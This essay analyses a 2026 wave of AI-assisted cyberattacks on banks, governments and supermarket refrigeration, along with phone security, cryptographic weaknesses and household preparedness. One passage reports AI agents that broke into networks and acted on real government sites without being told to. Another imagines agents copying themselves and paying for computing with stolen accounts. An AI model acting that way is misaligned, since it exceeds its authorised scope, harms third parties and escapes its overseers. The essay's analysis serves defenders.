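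The breaches varied widely in size. Shinhan Bank reported that its breach affected about 25,000 customers and exposed incomes and loan limits, while KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers and Hana 89. The attacker seems to have taken whatever data was in the first system they could get into, although an attacker who targeted large databases and was usually stopped early would produce a similar pattern. Lee (2026) reports in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* that regulators were looking at weaknesses in the banks' internal support systems.

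The indirect cost may have been larger. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3% at the five largest lenders, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October. Fixed-term deposits also fell, by about 0.3%, after rising for five months. The breaches probably contributed, but 30 September was the end of a quarter, when companies may hold unusual amounts of cash. It would help to know whether withdrawals were faster at the banks that had lost data than at Woori and NongHyup, two big banks that were not on the regulators' list.

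AI most likely helped attackers reach a wider range of targets. Criminals have long used automatic scanners to look for one known weakness on thousands of machines, but a scanner stops when it encounters something its author did not expect. An AI agent can read the error message and try something else, so one person can attack many different firms at once, even if each has its own mixture of old systems.

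The attacker also did not need the strongest models. If a model like DeepSeek's is good enough against real banks, the delay before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones protects only organisations that already have decent defences.

Regulators reviewed 555 Korean financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23%. These firms had missed security patches, kept systems that their makers no longer supported, left networks unmonitored at night, or failed to check properly who was logging in from outside. Park does not report how many of the 16 victims were among the 130. If the victims were typical of the sector, about four of them would be. If twelve or more were, that would be good evidence that the agents mostly got in where firms had neglected basic security.

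### Government breaches and the Binance theft

The evidence is thinner for the American intelligence agencies. In *this week in security* for 29 November, Whittaker (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the CIA and other agencies were investigating a breach of data from an open-source intelligence system. Open-source intelligence is information that outsiders can also gather or buy, such as commercial satellite images. The data was unclassified, but records of what spies look at can reveal their interests.

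Officials suspected that the attackers had used Artex. This is weaker evidence than CrowdStrike's record of the instructions, and even if the officials were right, the attackers could have used Artex only to find a way in and done the rest by hand. The suspicion is plausible, though, because several kinds of attacker use the tool. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, mentions reports that Artex was behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Microsoft found that two Chinese groups, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, were relying on it to speed up their attacks. Such groups could already break into well-defended networks, so the tool probably adds more to their speed than to their ability.

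The same edition of Whittaker's newsletter reports two more federal breaches, neither with any sign of AI. Hackers got into the Treasury unit that collects reports of suspected money laundering. Earlier in the year, the Air Force lost control of part of its main cloud system, which it uses for pay, maintenance and tracking munitions, among other things.

Accounts of the Homeland Security breach don't mention AI either. Whittaker (2026), in *this week in security* for 1 November, reports that a hacker took the names, phone numbers and email addresses of more than 40,000 of the department's staff from a login system, and that a transparency group then published them. The department cannot undo this harm with a patch, because the people who downloaded the list still have it. Whittaker blames cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would have weakened the department's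 defences whether or not the attacker used AI.

The Binance theft was the largest cryptocurrency robbery in history, at about $6.3 billion, most of it taken within 20 minutes. Binance at first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, then kept looking for other points of entry. The FBI held North Korea responsible. Neither Whittaker nor Nanos and colleagues report any use of AI. The speed isn't evidence of AI, since an ordinary program can move cryptocurrency in seconds. North Korean hackers were also robbing exchanges years before AI agents could help them. They may well have used AI in the preparation, but nobody has shown that they did.

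Excluding the Binance theft, the known harm from the autumn's AI-assisted break-ins is mainly stolen data, interrupted services and cleanup costs.

In a few cases, AI agents attacked systems nobody had told them to attack. In July, an OpenAI model under test broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, but called the impact minimal. These cases differ from the problem the conference predicted, in which people use AI to attack others.

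### What the National Cyber Security Centre saw

The fullest official account of the autumn's attacks is NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November. It describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using what the agency calls "agentic offensive frameworks", meaning harnesses such as Artex. The agency also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, but expects the tools in use to change.

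In these incidents, the software found an organisation's internet-facing services and tried to break into them in quick succession. Some services went down. In other cases, the attacker gained a foothold from which agents or people could go further into the network.

Whitehouse quotes the agency's main finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents also used common tools that a typical attacker could already get. But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers ran the frameworks on cheap open models or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers. According to Martin, the agency found that the frameworks worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned from their failures immediately.

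The weaknesses included forgotten keys (passwords that programs use to talk to each other) and interfaces that organisations had left unprotected. Whittaker adds weak passwords and accounts with no second login check.

An old weakness does harm only if someone looks for it. Suppose 10,000 organisations each have one, and checking an organisation takes four hours of skilled work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year can check 500 of them, so each organisation has a 5% chance of being checked that year. A hundred copies of an AI agent, working day and night at the same pace, would check all 10,000 in 400 hours, or about 17 days. These figures are invented, but they show how a forgotten key could be fairly safe for years and then become dangerous without any new kind of attack.

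The NCSC said that "nearly everything" it had seen was preventable with good ordinary practice, and its *Cyber chief*, a summary of its annual review, blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. This is quite different from the picture that Claude Mythos Preview created in April, in which AI finds flaws that nobody knew about. An organisation can do everything right and still be open to such a flaw until the software's maker ships a patch, as happened with PHP.

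If attackers mostly use old weaknesses, the damage should fall on neglected networks and ease as their owners fix them, whether before or after an attack. Whitehouse seems to mean something like this when he calls the wave of "low sophistication but high volume" activity a "forced correction". If attackers mostly use unknown flaws, the damage would be spread more evenly and would last as long as models kept finding more of them.

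The NCSC learns mainly of attacks that somebody notices. The current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but an attacker who quietly used an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear in the reports. The agency's "none" therefore applies only to the attacks it saw. The agency has also urged organisations to do the basics for years, and this finding suits that message, but the Korean inspections independently found the same sort of neglect.

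Attacks that are preventable in principle may not be preventable soon. A large organisation may not have a complete list of its own machines, let alone of the keys on them. David Chismon, the technology chief who helped write the NCSC's post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. The frameworks may also become stealthier, so that watching for a sudden burst of login attempts is no longer enough to detect them.

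### Counting the attacks

The NCSC did not quantify the marked rise it described. The most useful public count is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker that Miessler (2026) introduced in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. It lists published reports of attacks in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI ran at least part of the attack | Share |
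|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the remaining cases, AI only assisted a person, for example by writing a convincing email. If reports continue at the same pace through December, 2026 will end with about 200 attacks, about 90 of them run by AI. The change in what attackers use AI for would then be more striking than the growth in how many use it. The total will have grown 2.5-fold, a little more slowly than in 2025, when it tripled, but the number of attacks run by AI will have grown about sevenfold.

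Miessler grades the evidence as confirmed for 146 of the 289 cases, strong for 110 and suspected for 33. Only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers as sources. The list also includes many frauds that involve no break-in, such as a romance scam that used AI-made pictures of Brad Pitt, so the third column is a better guide to the Hackening than the second. A companion index covers 154 open-source harnesses for attacking networks. Attackers had used 14 of them in real operations, and investigators had tied seven to confirmed breaches.

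Miessler warns that these counts cover only what people noticed and wrote up. An entry can cover one victim or a whole campaign, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the damage.

A larger problem is that nobody has a matching count of attacks without AI. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 serious break-ins every year, using AI in 5% of them one year and 50% the next. AI-assisted break-ins would have risen tenfold, but there would be no more victims than before. To show that AI had made the internet more hostile, one would also need evidence that total break-ins, or at least the losses per break-in, had risen. Hiscott and Hendrycks were probably right when they wrote in October of an "unusually high number" of serious risks and incidents, but checking that claim requires knowing the usual number.

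Counts of attempted attacks are no substitute, because sources differ in what they count as an attempt. Choi (2026), in *Hacking attempts on BOK, state lenders top 1 million*, reports that South Korea's central bank and three state-owned lenders logged over a million attempts between January and September 2026, or roughly 900 a day each. A House of Lords report that Whitehouse quotes puts attempted attacks on Britain's defence systems at over 90,000 a year. Four financial institutions are unlikely to attract about 15 times as many attacks as the British military, so the two figures almost certainly count different things, perhaps every suspicious connection in one case and only serious efforts in the other.

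Ransomware payments, insurance claims, police reports and breach notices to regulators would make a better baseline, because most of these records began before AI agents existed. Insurers and police usually need months to compile a year's figures, so most of the evidence on autumn 2026 will appear in 2027. If losses did rise, researchers will still have to work out how much of the increase came from AI and how much from other causes, such as the cuts that Whittaker blames.

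Reports of AI attacks would probably have increased in 2026 even without more attacks, because journalists and security firms now look for AI in every incident, and mentioning AI makes a better story. Torres (2026), in *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*, says that hackers were "perhaps using AI agents" when they attacked refrigeration in French supermarkets. This is a guess, and people repeating it could easily drop the "perhaps". Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, complains that "pretty much anything off-script is being called 'hacking'" when an AI system does it.

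Victims also have reasons to say that an attack used AI. A company that lost its customers' data would rather blame AI than a password it had failed to change. In November the US government's AI task force gave victims another reason by urging regulators to be lenient with those hit by AI-powered attacks for at least 12 months. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, says the aim is to encourage voluntary reporting, and he thinks the policy makes sense in the short term. But if it works, reported attacks will rise in 2027 even if actual attacks do not, which will make the forecast harder to score.

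The tracker probably misses most AI-assisted attacks, while exaggerating how fast they are growing. Many victims never notice a break-in, and those who do often cannot tell an AI agent from an ordinary script. Reports also lag behind attacks, as the Air Force breach shows.

### The comparison with March 2020

Joshua Achiam was talking about growth when he said that October felt like 1 March 2020, so the small number of AI-run attacks at the time doesn't refute him. The United States had confirmed fewer than 100 cases of COVID-19 on that date. By the end of the month it had confirmed about 190,000, which means the total had doubled about eleven times, or roughly once every three days.

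In Miessler's data, attacks that AI at least partly ran were doubling about every four months. Even at that rate, a thousandfold increase would take more than three years. The NCSC's account suggests a sudden acceleration in September, which the annual totals could hide, so the true rate in the autumn may have been higher. Figures from early in the pandemic had a flaw similar to the tracker's, since confirmed cases grew faster than infections as doctors tested more people every week.

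The best evidence for Achiam's comparison is the improvement in the tools. Models beat AISI's hardest range within about seven months of first finishing the easier one. If attackers get models that good, hacking may jump rather than grow smoothly. It also has plenty of room to grow, since Korean inspectors found eight times as many firms with weak security as there were known victims.

Break-ins can also spread from one victim to the next. Nanos and colleagues mention a breach that began at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, and then hit Cursor, Notion and Uber. The rest of their list of recent events supports the comparison only weakly, because it includes failed upgrades that they say happened "without any help from AI".

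But unlike people with COVID-19, hacked organisations don't go on to infect others, so attacks will increase only if more people take up the tools or existing attackers run more of them. An organisation that learns of a forgotten key can also often replace it the same day, which is much faster than any remedy available for COVID-19 in 2020. If today's cheap agents mostly get into the quarter of firms with basic deficiencies, growth will slow as those firms either fall victim or fix their problems. Better models could then let attackers into firms that are safe now, much as a new variant infects people who were immune to earlier ones.

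An epidemic may also be the wrong comparison because the disruption could continue without peaking or requiring a lockdown. In the week of the PHP emergency, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) concluded in *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* that the predicted disaster was real but looked different from what people had imagined. They thought weeks in which websites suddenly go offline for repairs might become normal. That would be a lasting nuisance with occasional serious losses.

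In a speech on 7 August, published as *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier 2026), Bruce Schneier said that AI would change the speed, scale, scope and sophistication of hacking. He thinks human hackers' limited time and fear of punishment have protected everyone else. The rise in hacking that the NCSC dates from September bears out his predictions about speed and scale. The autumn's evidence on sophistication is weaker. Whitehouse calls most of the activity unsophisticated, although state groups that used PHP2Shell before many owners had patched are an exception.

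Like the optimists at Mozilla, Schneier can imagine a future in which AI has rid software of accidental flaws, which would end much of the surge. He is less hopeful about tax codes and other rules, because AI can find loopholes faster than legislatures close them. Even if software makers fixed every flaw in their products, attackers could still use forgotten keys, reused passwords and old machines that people have lost track of. AI could help with those problems too, but it would have to work inside each organisation.

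In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI's effects will come more slowly. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. The best support for this in hacking is that attackers did less than the models could do. By August, attackers were known to have used only about one in 400 of the year's new flaws. Thieves also still have to turn what they steal into money, and about half of the loss from the autumn's largest theft looked as if it might be recoverable.

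Hacking may be a partial exception to their view. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones, and breaking into a computer is checkable because an agent can tell at once whether it got in. A lone attacker with a copied tool also doesn't have to retrain colleagues or persuade a committee before using it.

Hacking could surge even if its pace depends on how quickly people and organisations change, because most of the slow organisations are defenders. In June, Korean authorities began discussing whether to relax the rules that separate banks' networks from outside services, so that banks could use AI to find their own weaknesses sooner. On 8 October, about a week after the first attacks, the government was still considering the change.

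## Whether phones and essential services could fail

Phones are a partial exception to the pattern of defenders responding slowly, because Apple and Google write the operating systems for nearly all of them and can offer a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days. Mowshowitz reports that some people at the conference worried that they would have to assume any connected phone is rooted, even though phones are among the best-protected computers that ordinary people own.

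An attacker usually needs several flaws to "root" an up-to-date phone remotely, which means taking full control of it. The attack starts with something the phone accepts from strangers, such as a web page, a picture or a message. A flaw in the program that opens it gives the attacker control of only that program, because phones run each app in a "sandbox" that keeps it from reaching the rest of the phone. The attacker needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and often a third in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to gain full control.

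Phone hardware also makes hacking harder. Many phones keep their most important cryptographic keys in a separate chip and never send them to the main processor. Phones also check at start-up that nobody has altered the system software, so a restart often removes an intruder. Some recent models label each piece of memory and stop any program that uses the wrong label, which blocks many attacks that exploit memory errors, the kind of flaw Claude Mythos Preview mostly found. But an intruder who controls a phone while its owner is using it can still read whatever is on the screen.

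A method that needs several flaws is also likely to stop working sooner. Suppose it depends on four flaws, and the phone's maker has a 10% chance of fixing each one in any month. Fixing any of the four breaks the method, so it has a 66% chance of surviving one month and about an 8% chance of surviving six, compared with a 53% chance of surviving six months for a method that needs one flaw. These figures are invented, and an attacker with spare flaws could replace a broken part, but the example shows why regular updates help so much to protect phones.

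Once a manufacturer stops updating a phone, an attack that works on it will keep working as long as the phone is in use. Old models also lack newer hardware defences, and anyone who studies the patch for a newer phone may learn how to attack an older one with the same flaw. Cheap Android phones are often the most vulnerable, because each manufacturer has to adapt Google's updates to its own models and may stop after a few years.

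### What AI changes for phones

Most of the 2026 evidence on phones is indirect and comes from code they share with other computers. Android uses the Linux kernel, for which GPT-6 Cyber built hundreds of exploits, and many phones run Chrome, which received a record number of fixes in June. To root a phone, an attacker would still have to link several flaws and get past protections that many Linux computers lack, but these results suggest that AI could supply most of the parts of such an attack. Apple and Google have had similar help from AI since April as partners in Project Glasswing, and unlike the volunteers who maintain PHP, they have the staff to act on it.

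Mass attacks are harder to sustain than targeted ones because they are harder to hide. Suppose each time an attacker uses a method, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody notices and reports it. An attacker who targets 1,000 phones has about a 90% chance of keeping the method secret, while one who targets 100,000 has almost none. This is one reason governments with phone spyware such as Pegasus have mostly used it on specific people, such as journalists and politicians.

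There have been exceptions. In 2019 Google's security researchers revealed that, for at least two years, a few hacked websites had attacked every iPhone that visited them. The sites had thousands of visitors a week, far more people than a typical spyware operation reaches but still a tiny share of all iPhone users.

If AI makes hacking methods easy to replace, attackers will have less reason to hold back. The NCSC report that Whitehouse quotes predicts that, for this reason, they will show "less caution over losing an access" by 2028. The report covers computer systems in general, but the same reasoning applies to phones. Attackers might use a method on millions of phones and accept that it will stop working within weeks. Owners of updated phones would then be at risk for repeated short periods, while owners of old phones would be at risk permanently.

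"Any phone could be rooted" means only that no phone is immune, which was already true before AI. Whether "every phone should be treated as rooted" is good advice depends on how many phones attackers control, how much owners could lose, and what they would give up by taking the precaution. Suppose an intruder would cost a typical owner $5,000. If attackers control one phone in 10,000, the average owner's expected loss is 50 cents. If they control one in 100, it is $50, and many people would still rather accept that risk than give up banking, private messages and login codes on their phones.

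A diplomat whose phone could expose an informant has much more to lose and is much more likely to be a target, so the advice may already make sense for such people. But it only helps if they have something safer to switch to. Moving everything to an old laptop could make them less safe, because programs on a laptop can often read one another's files.

The evidence gives most people with a supported phone little reason to adopt the rule. That would change only if the share of phones that attackers control rose sharply, and updates are the main protection against such a rise.

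### Certificates and encryption

Updates protect a phone only if the phone can distinguish a real update from a forgery. It does this by checking a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. When someone connects to a bank, their web browser also relies on signatures to check that the other computer belongs to the bank. The two computers then set up a secret key to scramble the messages between them.

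The bank proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document that works a little like a passport. A border officer can accept a stranger's passport by trusting the government that issued it. Similarly, browsers and phones store a list of trusted "root" authorities, which vouch for intermediate authorities, which vouch for websites. Most of these authorities can vouch for any website, so a failure at one can endanger sites that have never used it.

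*Bunkering down*, Webb's (2026) account of closing his servers, mentions a failure of this kind in October, a "root certificate problem" that let attackers place themselves between a visitor and a supposedly secure site. Nanos and colleagues list bogus intermediate keys at the certificate company eMudhra among the events in the weeks before 30 November. These may be the same problem, although roots and intermediates are different levels of the certificate system.

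To repair the damage, browser makers can usually block one bad intermediate without disturbing the rest, but removing a root cuts off every site that relies on it. In either case, the attacker also has to control part of the route between the victim and the site, such as a shared Wi-Fi network or an internet provider, so a bad certificate is more useful against chosen people or one provider's customers than against the whole internet at once.

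A weakness in the underlying mathematics would be more serious. Signatures and key agreement rely on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, would take too long to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. If someone found a fast way to do that, everyone using RSA would have to switch to a different method. Correcting a few lines of code would not help, because the program would already be working as designed.

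On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about discoveries that researchers at each company had made independently during tests of unreleased models. They found that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have mathematical weaknesses, which were there from the start. The companies say these pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics.

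The statement does not name an algorithm, and the harm depends on which one is weak. Nanos and colleagues explain that websites commonly use elliptic-curve methods to protect traffic and RSA to prove identity, and that 40% of new certificates tracked by Cloudflare use RSA. An attacker who could forge signatures could impersonate a bank or distribute a false software update until everyone stopped accepting the weak signatures. Breaking key agreement would let an attacker read traffic, including traffic recorded years ago, which later upgrades could not protect.

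The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that on 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. But in its own notice that day, the NSA called the weaknesses a "significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. Both assessments can be true if very few people can use the weaknesses so far. The NSA also has to protect information that must stay secret for decades, so it would worry about recorded traffic long before an ordinary bank customer needed to.

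Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. The companies know what they found, but they and the government also have reasons to avoid a panic. How the companies treat their own systems is better evidence than their reassurance. Both have moved up their switch to post-quantum methods, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish earlier. They would hardly take on that expense if they thought the danger was a decade off, but they would presumably be moving even faster if they expected attacks within weeks.

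Secrecy may not last long because others could find the same weaknesses independently, which is also why embargoes on software flaws are getting harder to keep. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and the statement warns that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The statement does not specify whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, a third discovery is more likely.

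Nanos and colleagues, writing before the joint statement, expected any hurried change of cryptography to cause outages, because AI would write changes faster than people could review them. They noted that a router upgrade had recently led the Federal Aviation Administration to ground flights. Disruption in early 2027 is more likely to come from websites failing during a rushed migration than from criminals reading everyone's bank traffic.

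### From a hacked computer to a physical stoppage

Intruders usually get into a water or power company through its office network, which staff use for email and billing. The computers that run pumps, circuit breakers or production lines are normally on a separate network. To stop a machine from the office network, an intruder has to find a route between the two, learn which controller does what and change its settings. Customers run short only if staff then fail to notice or reverse the change in time.

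Separating the control network from other networks makes the route into it harder to find, and some companies use equipment that lets data leave the control network but not enter it. Workers who can turn a valve or close a breaker by hand can undo much of the damage even if they have lost every computer. Mechanical safety devices, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, work regardless of the commands an intruder sends to the controller. But AI can help intruders with unfamiliar industrial equipment, as AISI found when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated control system.

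Spare stock gives companies time to make repairs before customers run short. If shops hold three days' supply, customers may never hear about a failure that takes two days to repair, but a five-day repair would leave them with a two-day shortage. Water towers often hold several hours' supply or more. Electricity is harder to stockpile, because grids store little of it and generation has to match use from second to second.

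The attack on the Japanese brewer Asahi in September 2025 stopped production without going through these steps. Ransomware disabled the system that handled orders and deliveries, and most of the company's 30 factories in Japan stopped working. Within days the country was close to running out of Asahi Super Dry, its most popular beer. The intruders didn't need to touch the brewing equipment, because factories that can't ship their beer soon run out of room to store it.

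Separating the breweries' machines from the office network could not have prevented this. Employees helped by taking orders by phone and fax, and the breweries restarted within the week, although deliveries took months to return to normal. Such manual work can keep a large company's most important products moving, but it can't replace the company's computers. Drinkers could also buy beer from rival brewers, whereas a household can't switch to another water company.

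### The refrigeration attacks

The attackers who warmed Europe's supermarket fridges in autumn 2026 could reach the controllers directly from the internet, so they too did not have to cross from an office network. On the night of 11 October, attackers changed the defrost settings at about 700 French sites. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a French government report, describes heavy losses of food and at least 15 fires. The victims included large chains, small butchers, food factories and a slaughterhouse.

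A similar wave of attacks followed on the night of 1 November. Martin (2026) reports in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that it affected businesses in at least 11 European countries. In Belgium the attackers put units into defrost mode, and some Swedish freezers were set to 50°C. Technicians at a Belgian refrigeration company spent all night and the next morning disconnecting units, according to Zorz (2026) in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*. The company's chief executive said a thorough repair required physical changes to the equipment as well as a software update.

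The refrigerator attacks did not require an advanced AI model. ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) quotes Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace, who blamed exposed controllers, default passwords and unsupported software, and said that nobody had used a previously unknown flaw. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), by the security firm DomainTools Investigations, calls the method "trivial". The attacks are therefore weak evidence about AI, but better evidence of how much physical equipment an attacker can reach without much skill, which is a good reason to worry about cheap AI agents that can search for more of it.

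The damage varied from place to place, partly because of differences in safeguards. Attackers tampered with the cooling at three sites of France's national blood service, but independent monitoring saved the stored products. A butcher in Athens found his unit set to 150°C, and a technician regained control after two hours, in time to save the meat. The Swedish chain ICA said the attack affected only a small number of its stores, which were connected outside its central network. Xinhua's *Refrigeration disruptions hit supermarkets across Europe amid cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports that 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland took chilled and frozen food off sale but kept selling everything else.

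The harm was therefore spoiled food and expense, which ABC News puts in the millions of dollars, rather than empty shops nationwide. The fires were more worrying because they could have killed people even at a store with plenty of spare stock.

The European Commission and several EU security bodies issued a joint statement on 4 November. CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026), a Swedish government summary, lists the advice, which is to check whether cooling and other connected control systems are covered by the security warnings and to install updates quickly. This advice doesn't help owners of controllers whose makers have stopped issuing updates. The American advisory, issued a day later, is more useful to them. Matishak's *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks* (2026) reports that it also told operators to find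 every system reachable from the internet and remove remote access they don't need. The agencies warned that hospitals, transport firms and chemical plants rely on the same kind of equipment.

France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Martin lists traces of Farsi text, tools and infrastructure among the evidence, and notes that Iran routinely denies such operations. CERT-FR says the unit had claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April. DomainTools Investigations objects that nobody outside the French government has verified the evidence. Two Russia-aligned groups claimed the attacks, but their video contained only details already public.

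The French attribution does not cover the November wave. The same unit could have carried it out, or imitators who had read about the first wave in the three weeks since. Imitators would be the worse news for the forecast, because fear of retaliation may restrain a government but does not stop the spread of a method that anyone can copy.

### Power and water

The French investigators also linked the Iranian unit to simultaneous attacks on equipment at several small hydroelectric plants. CERT-FR calls the effects "moderate" and gives no figure for lost power. In another case, in April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small dam in western Norway and released about 500 litres of extra water per second for four hours before anyone stopped them, or about 7 million litres in all. Nobody was hurt.

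The best-measured cyberattack to cut off customers is still the one on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015. Skilled and patient intruders moved from the office networks of three electricity distributors into their control systems and opened circuit breakers, which left about 225,000 customers without power. Crews restored power within about six hours because they could drive to the substations and switch it back on by hand.

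These cases suggest that attackers can readily cause short, local interruptions. A blackout lasting days would require more, such as damage to equipment that is slow to replace, or repeated attacks that undo the crews' repairs. Large transformers can take a year or longer to replace. But a model's skill at breaking into Windows networks doesn't necessarily enable it to destroy a transformer, and the equipment has its own protection. An operator that has replaced its field crews with remote control would recover more slowly than Ukraine did.

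### How many failures become one

Services that share a supplier can fail across a whole country at once. Suppose a country has 1,000 food warehouses, and each fails independently on one day in 100. About ten will be out of action on a typical day, and the chance that 30 or more fail together is less than one in a million, so the others can nearly always cover for them. Now suppose that all 1,000 use the same controller, and attackers exploit it to shut them all down on one day in 100. The average is still ten failures a day, but when an attack succeeds, no warehouse is left to cover for the others.

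The refrigeration attacks fell between these extremes. French investigators traced the weaknesses to older equipment from a few makers, mainly Danfoss and Copeland, so one method worked in many shops. But SuperValu's trouble was limited to a single model, and most shops evidently used something else or kept that model off the open internet. Whitehouse cites a count of 10,300 exposed refrigeration systems worldwide, far fewer than the number of food shops.

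Timing matters because repair workers are scarce. Suppose a region has 20 refrigeration technicians who can each restore four sites a day. If 700 sites fail over a year, that is about two a day, which one technician could repair in half a day. But an attacker can make all 700 fail on the same night, and then the last site waits almost nine days. The food at most sites will have spoiled long before then, even though each fault is as easy to repair as the one in the Athens butcher's shop.

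If hospitals, water companies and phone networks all had to replace controllers in the same week, they would need the same few specialists. A utility that can run its pumps by hand for a day may also lack the staff to do it for a month.

Internet equipment could also fail at the same time. Daily Baltic's *Cyberattacks on supermarket fridges expose infrastructure vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a warning from Juhan Lepassaar, the head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, that "tomorrow it could be internet routers". A mass failure of routers would be harder to fix than one of fridges, because technicians download updates and instructions over the internet.

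Webb considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI agents copy themselves from one hacked computer to the next and pay for their computing with stolen accounts. His timeframe for this is "6-12 months", the same as in the conference forecast, and he asks whether anyone has a plan for restarting the internet afterwards. Power companies have such plans for their grids, which they have to restart in stages. Webb suggests barriers between national networks, so that operators could clean one part at a time.

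His estimate rests on little more than the state of the tools and a recent theft of account keys. The agents he describes would also be vulnerable, because most would depend on models run by a few companies, which could cancel the stolen accounts. Copies of large open-weight models need powerful machines, which are fairly easy to track down. Webb himself rated the October emergency at no more than 4.0 on his scale of outages, a level that means broad inconvenience without threat.

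Power and communications failures can prolong each other. Power companies direct their repair crews by phone and data link, and phone networks need electricity. Many mobile masts have batteries that last only a few hours. If crews without their own radios didn't restore most of the supply in that time, they would have to keep working without being able to call the control room.

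## Whether individuals should prepare

Mowshowitz argues that households should prepare a little, both in what they keep at home and in how they protect their accounts, even though they can't restart the grid or repair their bank's software. He writes that basic preparation is cheap and that being without it when you need it is "a large mistake", so it is worth having as insurance. The opening of the essay doesn't list particular purchases, so readers have to work out what counts as basic.

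### The insurance argument

The argument also requires that trouble is likely enough and that the preparation would work. A $30 helmet is cheap, and being hit on the head by a small meteorite without one would be terrible, but hardly anyone should wear a helmet for that reason, because such a hit is so unlikely.

How likely a disaster must be to justify preparing depends on the cost of preparing and the loss it would avert. Suppose $300 of preparation would avert a $10,000 loss. Preparing pays off on average if the chance of needing it exceeds 300/10,000, or 3%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should expect a net gain of $700 from preparing ($1,000 in averted losses minus the $300 spent), while someone who puts it at 1% should expect a net loss of $200. Two people who agree on the price of supplies and the harm of a blackout can therefore still disagree about whether to prepare. If the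 chance really was 0.1%, someone who kept the $300 and was then caught without supplies made a good decision that turned out badly.

A loss of $10,000 is also a high estimate for a few days without power or water. Many households would lose a freezer of food and pay for a hotel or some takeaway meals. If that comes to $1,000, spending $300 to avoid it makes sense only if the chance exceeds 30%. But $30 of water and tinned food might avert much of that loss, and the threshold for that purchase is near 3%. It is better to calculate this for each item separately, because the first few purchases usually provide most of the benefit. Someone who relies on refrigerated medicine or a powered medical device has far more at stake and should prepare even if the odds of an outage are much lower.

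The threshold also depends on how well the preparation works and how long it lasts. If the supplies are the wrong ones half the time, the threshold doubles to 6%. If they last five years, a chance of about 0.6% a year is enough to justify buying them. Stored food takes up shelf space but adds little expense if the household eats it before it expires.

Preparation that also helps in a storm depends less on the forecast. Suppose storms and ordinary breakdowns already give a household a 2% chance of needing its $300 kit. The forecast then has to add only one percentage point to reach the 3% that justifies buying it. If the ordinary risk is 4%, the kit is worth buying even for someone who thinks the conference was completely wrong. For a purchase that would help only in a hacking crisis, the forecast has to supply the full 3%. Since ordinary risks can be reason enough to store some water, the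 fact that doing so is sensible is no evidence that the forecast is right.

The same arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's view that the forecast is no reason to cancel a trip. Suppose a serious outage has a 3% chance of starting at some random point in the year, and being away from home when it starts would cost a traveller an extra $10,000. The chance that it starts during a particular one-week trip is about 0.06%, so cancelling saves about $6 on average, which doesn't justify giving up a $2,000 holiday. The answer would change if an attack were already under way at the destination.

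### Protecting accounts and devices

Security measures for accounts and devices mostly take time rather than money, and they protect against crimes that were common long before the Hackening. Suppose three hours of work, valued at $20 an hour, would prevent a $2,000 fraud. The work is again worth doing if the chance of the fraud is above 3%, and someone who uses one password everywhere probably faces a higher risk than that from ordinary criminals over a few years. These measures also help against attacks like the AI-assisted ones of autumn 2026, which mostly exploited weak passwords and other basic security lapses.

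| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
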